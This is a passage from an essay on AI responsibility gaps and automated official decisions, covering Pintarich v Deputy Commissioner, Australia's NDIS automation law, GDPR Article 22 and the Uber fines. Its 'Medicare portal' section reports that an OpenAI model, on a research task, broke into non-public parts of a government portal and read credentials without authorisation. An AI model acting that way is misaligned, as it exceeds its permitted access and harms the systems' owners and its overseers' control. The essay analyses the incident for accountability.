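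Tracing works less well when the earlier choice gave little hint of what would follow. The philosopher Manuel Vargas, who has criticised tracing, imagines a middle manager who is cruel to the staff he lays off. He is cruel because, as a teenager, he deliberately made himself more of a jerk to be popular. It is hard to believe that a 15-year-old could have foreseen the redundancies. Much the same is true of a programmer who wrote a date-handling routine in 1998 that the agency reused in its debt system decades later.

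### Meaningful human control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the phrase a philosophical definition with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, neither of which requires a person to approve each action.

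*Tracking* means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system would behave differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate how this can fail with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Its answers were right only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The debt program fails similarly. It is meant to find people who received more benefit than the law allows, but it responds to the month in which money arrived. It would have sent the care worker the same notice whether or not she had been entitled to every pound.

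*Tracing*, as a condition of control, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they must answer for it but overestimate what it can do. This leaves a gap in responsibility even though everyone acts in good faith. The benefits agency would have the same problem if the supplier's engineers knew that the program ignored pay periods but the manager who signed for it did not.

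The definition extends tracing from one person's past to a chain of people. A pilot has a duty to check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. But he has to rely on mechanics, inspectors and designers, so blame for a fault he could not have discovered may trace to them. Designers also have a duty not to make his checks unreasonably difficult.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack meets both conditions, and is plainly to blame. The definition also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. A ministry that wants to recover as much money as possible and a claimant who wants someone to look at her payslip will disagree about whether the debt program is under control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a disagreement about values.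 The definition still gives some support to the view that system-level judgement can be enough, since it allows a commander to have control over an attack he did not approve at the time.

### Doubts about the gap

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders do have control over autonomous weapons. A commander who decides whether to deploy a weapon can affect whether it does harm, even though he doesn't select its targets. More generally, Himmelreich thinks people can be morally responsible because they are in command. This answers Sparrow more directly than tracing does, because it holds that the commander never lost the relevant control.

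Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the problem looks insoluble only because people treat responsibility as one thing. It can mean that an act reflects someone's character, that she must give her reasons, or that others may sanction her. Even if nobody is responsible in one of these senses, somebody may be in another. The argument is persuasive for the benefits agency, whose manager can explain the system even if she doesn't deserve punishment. It may be less comforting to a victim who wants to know who did wrong.

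In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs challenges pessimists to say exactly when gaps occur and why they would be worrying. The manager's case shows why the first challenge is hard to meet. She is to blame if she took an unjustified risk, but if she took every reasonable precaution and something unforeseeable went wrong, the result looks like an ordinary accident. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a comparable point about weapons in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care, and people accept this as long as the risk was low enough and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas nobody yet agrees on what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also warn against letting engineers alone decide how much failure is tolerable, because experts may believe they did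 all that could be expected when a properly informed public would disagree.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) instead calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful because institutions need better records when nobody can find out who is responsible, but a different allocation of powers when the wrong people have control. Both problems can arise even when someone is responsible for the harm.

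John Danaher, by contrast, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome them. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may feel guilty for years whichever she saves, and the other patient's family may blame her. If a program makes the allocation, nobody has to bear that guilt or blame. Danaher recognises that delegation also has drawbacks, and his argument works only for real dilemmas. The care worker's case was not a real dilemma, since an official who read her payslip could have avoided wronging anybody. An institution might also describe a choice as tragic to avoid blame for spending too little on ventilators.

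### Closing the gap by naming someone

One way to ensure that somebody is responsible is for a person to volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Nyholm and Lang similarly want the people involved with opaque AI in healthcare to voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. A minister who did this for the debt program would give claimants somebody to question, and would have a strong motive to ask about the trial. But accepting responsibility doesn't make someone guilty. If the program failed despite every precaution, the minister would owe claimants answers and repair, but it would still be unjust to punish her as a wrongdoer.

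Organisations are often more inclined to name someone junior, who then becomes a moral crumple zone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed pilot error. Elish pointed out that automation had left the crew with little practice at flying manually, and that they received confusing information in the last few minutes.

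The pilots did make mistakes, so a person used as a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault and still take too much of the blame. An official who has to approve 400 notices in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If his screen doesn't show pay periods and his manager reprimands him for falling behind, blaming him for the care worker's notice mostly protects the people who set the quota. Blaming him would be fairer if he had enough time and the authority to stop the notice, but ignored the payslip he had been given. Adding a named person to a process can therefore make accountability worse, because a forum that has found someone to blame may stop asking questions.

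### Answering without one mind

Forums can avoid this by holding the organisation itself responsible. That seems odd if an organisation is only a collection of people, none of whom is to blame. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right, using a puzzle about voting. Suppose a panel of three decides whether to launch the debt program. They agree that it should launch if, and only if, the income rule is sound and the tax records are accurate.

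| | Is the rule sound? | Are the records accurate? | Should it launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two questions and acts on its answers, it will launch a program that two of its three members think it should not launch. The decision follows from the group's views on the two questions, not from what most members concluded about the launch. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and controls which one it takes. A benefits agency with an audit department, legal advice and the power to withdraw its program plausibly meets all three conditions. List and Pettit don't think the group's responsibility excuses its members, who may also be to blame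 for their own parts.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List points out that AI systems too are agents that pursue goals without being human, and tentatively allows that some could become responsible in the way companies are. He thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on liability for them. Today, only the liability option looks practical.

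An agency that counts as a group agent must still meet the awareness condition, and it becomes aware of things through its staff and records. Courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a British supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price because the manager who had failed to check the shelves was too junior to count as the company's "directing mind". In *Meridian* (1995), the Privy Council in London took a more flexible approach and treated an investment manager's knowledge as his company's, because a law requiring companies to disclose large shareholdings would otherwise have achieved little.

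Civil liability often requires no guilty mind. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, which does not help much if no employee did anything wrong. Under strict liability, an organisation pays for certain harms even if nobody was at fault. Victims can then be compensated without a search for culprits, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that strict liability cannot replace blame. Rich companies can afford to pay, and liability rarely applies to risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm, so the manager who skipped the trial would face no claim if the program happened to work.

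In a Singapore case, a legal question depended on what someone knew, but only programs had made the trades. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left its automated market with hardly any orders. The trading firm B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, a price its programmer had set in advance in case market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it.

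In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that, when a program follows fixed rules, a court should look at what its programmer knew from the time he wrote it until the contract was made. The programmer had not expected the price to be accepted only by mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance dissented, and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances.

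The majority's approach is a legal form of tracing, and it shows that courts can deal with a decision nobody considered at the time. But B2C2 won partly because of what its programmer had not known. If courts judged the benefits agency in the same way, the agency might be better off if its designers had never thought about back pay. Mance's test would give organisations less reason to stay ignorant, but courts would be judging them by a thought that nobody had. The majority's approach would be harder to apply to a learning system, whose programmer may know little about what it will do.

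### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI had one of its models research public spending on skin disease medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had trouble finding the information and took steps that nobody had authorised. It got into non-public parts of a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records.

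The model's entry into the portal and OpenAI's delay in reporting it raise different questions about blame. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the model entered the portal on 18 June, and that OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly available email address. There is no responsibility gap in the delay, because from August onwards people at OpenAI knew what had happened and decided what to do about it. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that they had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said they had thought of it as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical staff.

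The intrusion itself is closer to the cases that worried Matthias and Sparrow, since no person chose to enter the portal. The model tracked the goal of answering the question, but not the obvious reason against breaking into a government system to do so. Blame would have to be traced to whoever let it use the internet without adequate monitoring. OpenAI has since introduced alarms that go off during tests if a model misuses the internet, which suggests that better monitoring was possible but doesn't establish that anyone saw the need for it in June. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, so it can't be evidence of what anyone knew then. On Rosen's view, a forum would need to find an earlier warning that somebody ignored. On Sher's, it could ask whether people testing such capable agents should have seen the danger without a warning.

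The hearing met much of what Bovens requires. OpenAI sent a senior representative, who explained the delay, apologised and answered questions from a committee of 12 members of parliament. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Consequences were possible too, since the government was considering whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether to make companies report such incidents. None of this required anyone to have considered the intrusion beforehand.

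The forum's main weakness was that it relied on OpenAI for information. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI is also using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, so Australians have to trust the company, and to some extent its models, to find and report them. Press accounts of the hearing give more detail on why the company was slow to speak than on who approved the test conditions and what those people knew, which a forum would need to know to trace blame. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to attend. The Straits Times thought his presence would have attracted more coverage, but it would have improved the account only if he could have answered those questions.

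The hearing came too late to influence how OpenAI first handled the breach, but the company had already begun to act differently. Kwon said that the week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

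## Does a valid official decision need a human mental process?

The Singapore judges asked what a programmer had known because nobody was thinking about the trades when they happened. Australian judges have had to decide the more basic question of whether a letter that a tax official sent without reading it contained a decision at all. The answer affects accountability because an agency that has made a decision often can't simply reverse it, and people who want a court's help usually need a decision to challenge.

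### A letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The law allows this in some cases, such as when special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

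The two men spoke by phone in early December and understood their agreement differently. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered what to do about the interest.

Celantano then keyed some details into one of hundreds of template letters. A computer system produced the letter and sent it on 8 December, and he never read it. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano later told the trial judge that he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

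Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid on the last day allowed. If the letter settled his debt, it saved him about $317,700. But in May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90 within 14 days. A year later it agreed to waive part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich asked the court to set that decision aside. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again.

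### What the judges disagreed about

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, in the majority, accepted that the letter naturally meant what Pintarich thought it meant, but ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had decided only to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay tax that was already due. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000.

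The majority took this two-part test from *Semunigus*, a 1999 case about a member of a refugee tribunal. He had signed his decision and handed it to the registry the same day the applicant's adviser sent in more material. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, so the court only had to decide whether he had done enough to make it final. Moshinsky and Derrington acknowledged that Pintarich's case raised a different issue and that the test might not suit every issue, but they saw no reason not to apply it to the waiver.

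Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that officials usually decide in this way, but thought the description might soon be "an artefact of the past". He observed that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that people became involved only when somebody asked for a review. He concluded that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

Kerr would instead ask whether the agency was following its normal practices, and whether people outside it would understand its outward act as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. The letter to Pintarich passed because the officer handling his request, who had the power to grant it, sent it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Kerr compared it to a dictated letter that a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. A court order is also still a decision even if it doesn't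 express what the judge intended. Courts have procedures for correcting such mistakes, but nobody can just declare that there was never an order.

Kerr's approach would not necessarily have bound the tax office to its mistake. He pointed out that an agency can sometimes treat an earlier decision as void because of a serious legal error, but the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to argue this. To make that argument, the office would have had to say what was legally wrong with the waiver, whereas under the majority's test it only needed evidence that its officer had not been thinking about interest.

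### Whom the requirement protects

In Pintarich's case, a requirement of human thought protected the officials, although people usually propose it to protect those whom officials decide about. Pintarich had done what the letter asked, but the office was not held to the letter because nobody there had given it enough attention. If Celantano had read the letter and sent it anyway, the office would have found it much harder to say that he had reached no conclusion. Under a rule like this, an agency benefits from not checking what its computers send out.

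The requirement also means that the agency holds the best evidence. Pintarich could read the letter, but only Celantano could testify about what he himself had been thinking. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable. They thought such cases were unlikely to arise often, and noted that an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare as people and automated systems came to depend on one another more. He also worried about the bank, which may have lent money it would not otherwise have lent.

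The majority's test has some merit when a letter does harm. Suppose a software fault sends 5,000 people notices cancelling their pensions. It would help them if the law held that nobody had decided to cancel anything. The care worker could similarly argue that no official had concluded that she owed £640. But she would first have to discover that nobody had considered her case, and then find a forum that would hear her argument. As Kerr noted, many legally defective decisions have practical effects until a court sets them aside.

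Courts can give "decision" different meanings for different purposes. Both sets of reasons discuss a case in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The local council granted one application, and a court held that it had also decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone had separately thought about refusing it. The loser could therefore seek a review. The majority distinguished this case because it concerned access to review. Their distinction leaves room for a rule that lets people complain when nobody has considered their case, but doesn't let an agency use its own failure to think as a defence.

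The appeal judges suggested that Pintarich might also argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. All three then refused to let him do so, because he had not made these arguments at the trial, where the office might have brought different evidence. The legal scholar Anna Huggins reports in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal that October. She regards this as a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision.

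At a Senate hearing, Senator Eric Abetz asked the heads of the tax office how taxpayers could rely on its letters, and one of them, Neil Olesen, said the office would take steps to make its automated letters reliable. The office therefore had to explain itself to Parliament after the courts had ruled in its favour, although this did not get Pintarich his money back.

The case is a clear counterexample to the assumption that requiring human thought always makes an institution more accountable. It doesn't directly test the constitutive claim about accountability, because the majority were defining what counts as a decision under one tax law, and the machine had only filled in a letter.

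### Laws that attribute a computer's decision to an official

Legislators can settle the matter in advance with a deeming provision, which states that a program's output counts as an official's decision. Kerr gave the example of section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program can make decisions that stand as those of a government agency. If a program registers a business name under such a law, the agency can't disown the registration by proving that no official was thinking about it. Huggins cites a 2017 news article against the majority's view that cases like Pintarich's will be rare. The article listed 29 provisions in Australian law that authorised computers to make decisions. That number suggests how often mistakes could matter, though it doesn't measure how often they happen.

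Deeming provisions, which attribute automated decisions to an official, support both sides of the argument about human judgement. They show that a legal system can recognise a decision as valid without anyone having thought about the case. But legislators felt the need for such provisions, which suggests that the surrounding law is still based on the assumption that officials make the decisions.

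Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative decision only if legislation allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to judge whether a vague legal term applies). Under such a rule, a program could calculate Pintarich's interest but could not decide by itself whether waiving the interest was fair and reasonable.

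New Zealand's government describes a similar limit on a welfare law that passed its final parliamentary vote in May 2026. According to *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the welfare ministry will automate decisions that are "straightforward and do not require discretion", and staff will have more time for the people they help.

This limit fits the earlier argument that human judgement matters most where officials have discretion, but it can be hard to apply. The rule about the care worker's income seemed mechanical until her pay arrived late. A legislature can also make a decision suitable for automation by removing the discretion, as Dutch lawmakers did with student grants, so a ban on automating discretion doesn't guarantee that officials will keep any.

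### The Australian disability insurance law of 2026

Australia has gone further, with a bill introduced in May 2026 that gave the agency running its National Disability Insurance Scheme broad powers to automate decisions. The government introduced the bill mainly to slow the growth in the scheme's costs. The scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of parliament, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

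The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that those powers let a program make an "evaluative determination", which means "a discretion being exercised", "an evaluative judgement being made" or "a state of mind being formed". Whatever the program does is "treated, for all purposes, as administrative action taken by the CEO" of the agency. The statute thus attributes to the CEO, many thousands of times a day, the kind of conclusion that the majority could not find that Celantano had reached.

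The procedure is more restrictive than the definition. Before a program makes an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument", a public document that lists circumstances and the result that must always follow from each. For example, the answer might always be yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and always no if E, F, G or H is present. A person decides any other case. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, such as whether an inexpensive piece of equipment is on an approved list and consistent with the participant's plan.

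The government says this means that people will still handle "truly discretionary or evaluative circumstances". The chief executive reaches a view about a type of case in advance, and the program checks whether each claim belongs to that type. The program doesn't form a state of mind in any ordinary sense, so the arrangement combines system-level judgement with a legal fiction. How well it protects people depends on how carefully the chief executive thinks about the list.

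The bill named four provisions for automation, three of them about paying claims. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, too many for people to handle manually. The minister can add other provisions through an instrument that parliament may reject, and the agency is considering adding the age and residence requirements for joining the scheme. The government left out the new method for setting participants' budgets because it had not yet worked out what role a computer program should have in it.

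Parliament of Australia's memorandum describes several safeguards:

- The chief executive must authorise each use of a program in writing, and cannot delegate this power.
- The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what a person could validly do, and may replace a result that is not "correct or preferable".
- The agency must publish which provisions it has automated, and any notice of a decision that it already has to send must disclose that a computer took it.
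- The agency must report each year on the kinds of automated action that turned out to be wrong.
- People keep whatever rights of review they would have had if an official had decided.

A Senate inquiry heard calls for more transparency, and the bill came to require each instrument to be published seven days before the chief executive makes it. That gives disability organisations a chance to notice a bad rule, but very little time to test it.

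Two of the safeguards are weaker than they look, because a decision remains valid even if the chief executive failed to take reasonable steps or the agency failed to disclose that a computer had made the decision. The government says that thousands of decisions a day would otherwise be open to doubt, and people might lose support while courts resolved them. It adds that judicial review remains available. This is a good reason not to cancel every payment after one lapse, but the rule also means that someone who proves a lapse may gain nothing by doing so.

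The power to replace a result could lead to another case like Pintarich's. The government presents it as protection for participants, and it would protect someone whose claim a program had wrongly rejected. As described, though, the power isn't limited to mistakes that harm participants, and the chief executive can backdate the new decision to the day of the old one. The agency could therefore reverse an approval after a participant had relied on it. She would be better off than Pintarich in one respect, because the agency would have to conclude that the approval was wrong and could not claim that it had never happened.

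The disability news service abilityNEWS reported that the Greens and independent members still considered the bill's automated-decision powers too broad when the Senate voted. Parliament has since recorded royal assent, and the first provisions were due to start on 27 August (abilityNEWS, 2026). The Parliamentary Library quotes Georgia van Toorn, an expert on the scheme, on the assessment of people's needs. She argued that if algorithms determine who gets support, their rules and training data "must be open to scrutiny". The public instruments allow some scrutiny, but a list of circumstances doesn't show whether the software detects them correctly.

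The Senate amended the bill again on 18 August, after the government issued the memorandum, and Parliament passed it the next day, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). It is now Act No. 66 of 2026, and its part on automation was due to start seven days after royal assent.

### Reviewing a state of mind that nobody had

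A tribunal that reviews the merits of a decision can consider the facts afresh, so it makes little difference whether a person or a program decided first. A court conducting judicial review decides only whether the decision was lawful, often by examining how the official reached it. If a program made the decision and the official's state of mind is a fiction, the court must decide how far to treat that fiction as real.

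One reading of a deeming provision requires the court to assume that the chief executive really was satisfied of whatever the law requires, which would make it almost impossible to argue that she had overlooked something. Another reading is that the provision settles only whose act it was, and the court can compare what the program did with what the law required. The second reading is better for accountability, because under the first the agency could avoid questions by relying on the fiction that the chief executive was satisfied. The memorandum gives the second reading some support by stating that an automated action may be invalid even if the chief executive has followed all the safeguards.

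Courts often ask whether an official took the relevant considerations into account. From December 2026, participants and providers must claim within 90 days of receiving or giving support, but the chief executive can accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances. Suppose a woman claims on day 95 because she was in hospital, and a program rejects her claim as late. The court could see from the program's records that it had no information about her hospital stay, which is better evidence than an official's standard assurance that he considered everything. The court could then ask whether the agency should have sent late claims to a person. On the first reading of the provision, the court might have to accept that the chief executive had considered her illness.

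Judges in common-law countries also object when an official with discretion follows a policy so rigidly that she won't listen to anyone with something new to say. The Australian law requires something close to that rigidity, because the specified result must always follow from the listed circumstances. A claimant would probably do better to challenge the rule's content than its rigidity. She could argue that a listed circumstance was not objective enough for a program to detect, or that the chief executive could not lawfully have reached the specified result. If she won, the agency might have to correct the rule for everyone.

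A program can report that the claim was five days late, and for a fixed deadline that may be the only reason anyone needs. When the law calls for an evaluation, the agency must also explain why the circumstance that triggered the result should matter. As with the back-pay rule, it can give a genuine explanation only if the chief executive considered that question when she made the instrument.

*Good faith* is harder to review because the person who configures a program may have a grudge. An engineer might secretly add a rule that rejects claims from a care provider who has criticised the agency. The law would treat the rejections as decisions of the chief executive, who is honest and knows nothing about the rule. If a court looked only at her motives, it would find no bad faith. To deal with the abuse, it would have to look at the engineer's motives, much as the Singapore court looked at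 what the programmer knew, or hold that the chief executive could not lawfully have used such a rule whatever anyone intended.

The usual legal test for *bias* is whether a fair-minded observer might suspect that the decision-maker did not have an open mind. A program has no mind, and on a strict view every automated decision is prejudged, because the program's designers settled the outcome in advance. A court could more usefully ask whether the rule or the data put some group at an unjustified disadvantage, but that question is closer to discrimination law, and answering it requires statistics that a single claimant is unlikely to have.

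The Australian law also relaxes its fiction that a program's decision is the chief executive's own. Normally, an official who was involved in a decision may not review it personally, but the chief executive may review a program's decision. This makes sense if she has never seen the file. However, she did authorise the program and its rules, so a participant who thinks a rule is wrong would be asking the person who authorised it to judge it. Where the law gives the participant a right of appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, they can at least put the question to somebody else.

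## What laws on automated decisions require of the human involved

Australia's disability insurance law treats a computer program's decision as that of a chief executive who may never have heard of the case. European data protection law, by contrast, generally forbids organisations to make serious decisions about people by computer alone, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

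### From a French law of 1978 to Article 22

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule on automated decisions to a French data protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely on the basis of automated processing. A European directive turned the idea into a general right in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

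Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant decisions are online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The care worker's notice would qualify because it claims that she legally owes £640.

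Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which suggests that they must claim it. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines. That reading protects people who never object. If Article 22 were only a right to object, an agency could lawfully send 50,000 notices that no official had read and wait for complaints.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

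When a national law authorises the decision, the GDPR requires that law to contain suitable safeguards, but does not require human intervention to be one of them. Public bodies are the most likely to rely on this exception, so Article 22 may protect the care worker less against a benefits agency than against a bank.

Agencies also use programs to choose whom to investigate, and it is less obvious that this counts as a decision. The Dutch data protection authority, in advice published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2024), said that a fully automated tax assessment has legal effects under Article 22. It added that an agency will soon affect people significantly if it automatically stores or shares the result of a risk selection for other purposes. The agency would need a specific law to do this unless a human has intervened meaningfully. A claimant whom a program marks as a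 risk could therefore have a complaint before she receives a bill.

### How courts decide whether a human counts

Under the 2017 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve whatever the program produces, because human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The courts have applied this requirement to arrangements in which a person took some part.

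In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a German woman a loan, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would be responsible for a decision it could not explain, and SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would not be responsible for any decision. The court solved this legal version of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands by treating the step that determined the outcome as the decision, even though the bank announced the outcome.

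"Draws strongly" is still a vague standard. A loan officer who follows the score in 97 of 100 cases may be accepting it automatically, or she may have examined each application and usually agreed. The rate would be the same either way, so much depends on what evidence of her work the bank can produce.

In 2021, the Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to take back five British drivers and one Dutch driver because it had dismissed them by solely automated decisions (Butler, 2021, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*). Uber had not defended that case. In another case, it argued that a specialist team had reviewed the signs of fraud, and the district court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that supported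 the drivers, said that staff in Kraków had made the decisions and that the drivers had no chance to be heard.

In Pintarich's case, the Australian tax office benefited from evidence that its officer had not thought about the interest, whereas Uber lost because it could not prove that its staff had thought enough. Requiring human thought makes an institution more accountable only if the institution bears the consequences of failing to meet that requirement.

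Drivers also need to know what the staff were reviewing. Later in 2023, the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not obeying an order to be open about its use of automation in dismissing two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. *Netherlands*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's digest of the news coverage, reports that Uber said human teams had reviewed the decisions but that explaining more would reveal trade secrets. The drivers could not test the claim of human review without the information Uber was withholding.

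In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company might satisfy the requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

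The benefits agency could give such an explanation even if no one had considered the case beforehand. It could tell the care worker that she would owe nothing if the £1,900 had counted as autumn income, and she would then know to send her employer's letter. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch data protection authority's 2026 draft guidelines make the same connection, because they treat the purpose of an explanation as letting people check that the data are accurate and lawful, and then obtain human intervention or challenge the decision.

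### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation passed to the French regulator. It concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, in which software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

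Paganini (2026), in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, quotes the authority as saying "There was no human assessment here." *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, also refers to a complete absence of human intervention. These findings make the case legally easier than the one the Amsterdam appeal judges decided. It confirms that a serious decision needs a human unless an exception applies, but does not help determine how much the human must do.

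The Uber case also indicates when human review should happen. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions "first", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber points out that drivers can dispute a suspension. But a driver who wins a dispute after two weeks has already lost two weeks of income from the platform, much as a burglar who gets a hearing only after being imprisoned has already spent time in prison.

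Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. If a court accepts that staff reviewed the permanent deactivations, it will have to examine whether those reviews were meaningful.

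The case is awkward for the constitutive claim that there is no accountability without human reflection. If the authority is right, nobody considered the suspensions, yet Uber has had to defend them to the authority and may have to pay a very large penalty. But the authority is penalising Uber because nobody considered them, so the law treats the missing judgement as a wrong in its own right. The drivers, who complained in 2020, get no compensation from the fine, although the digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action.

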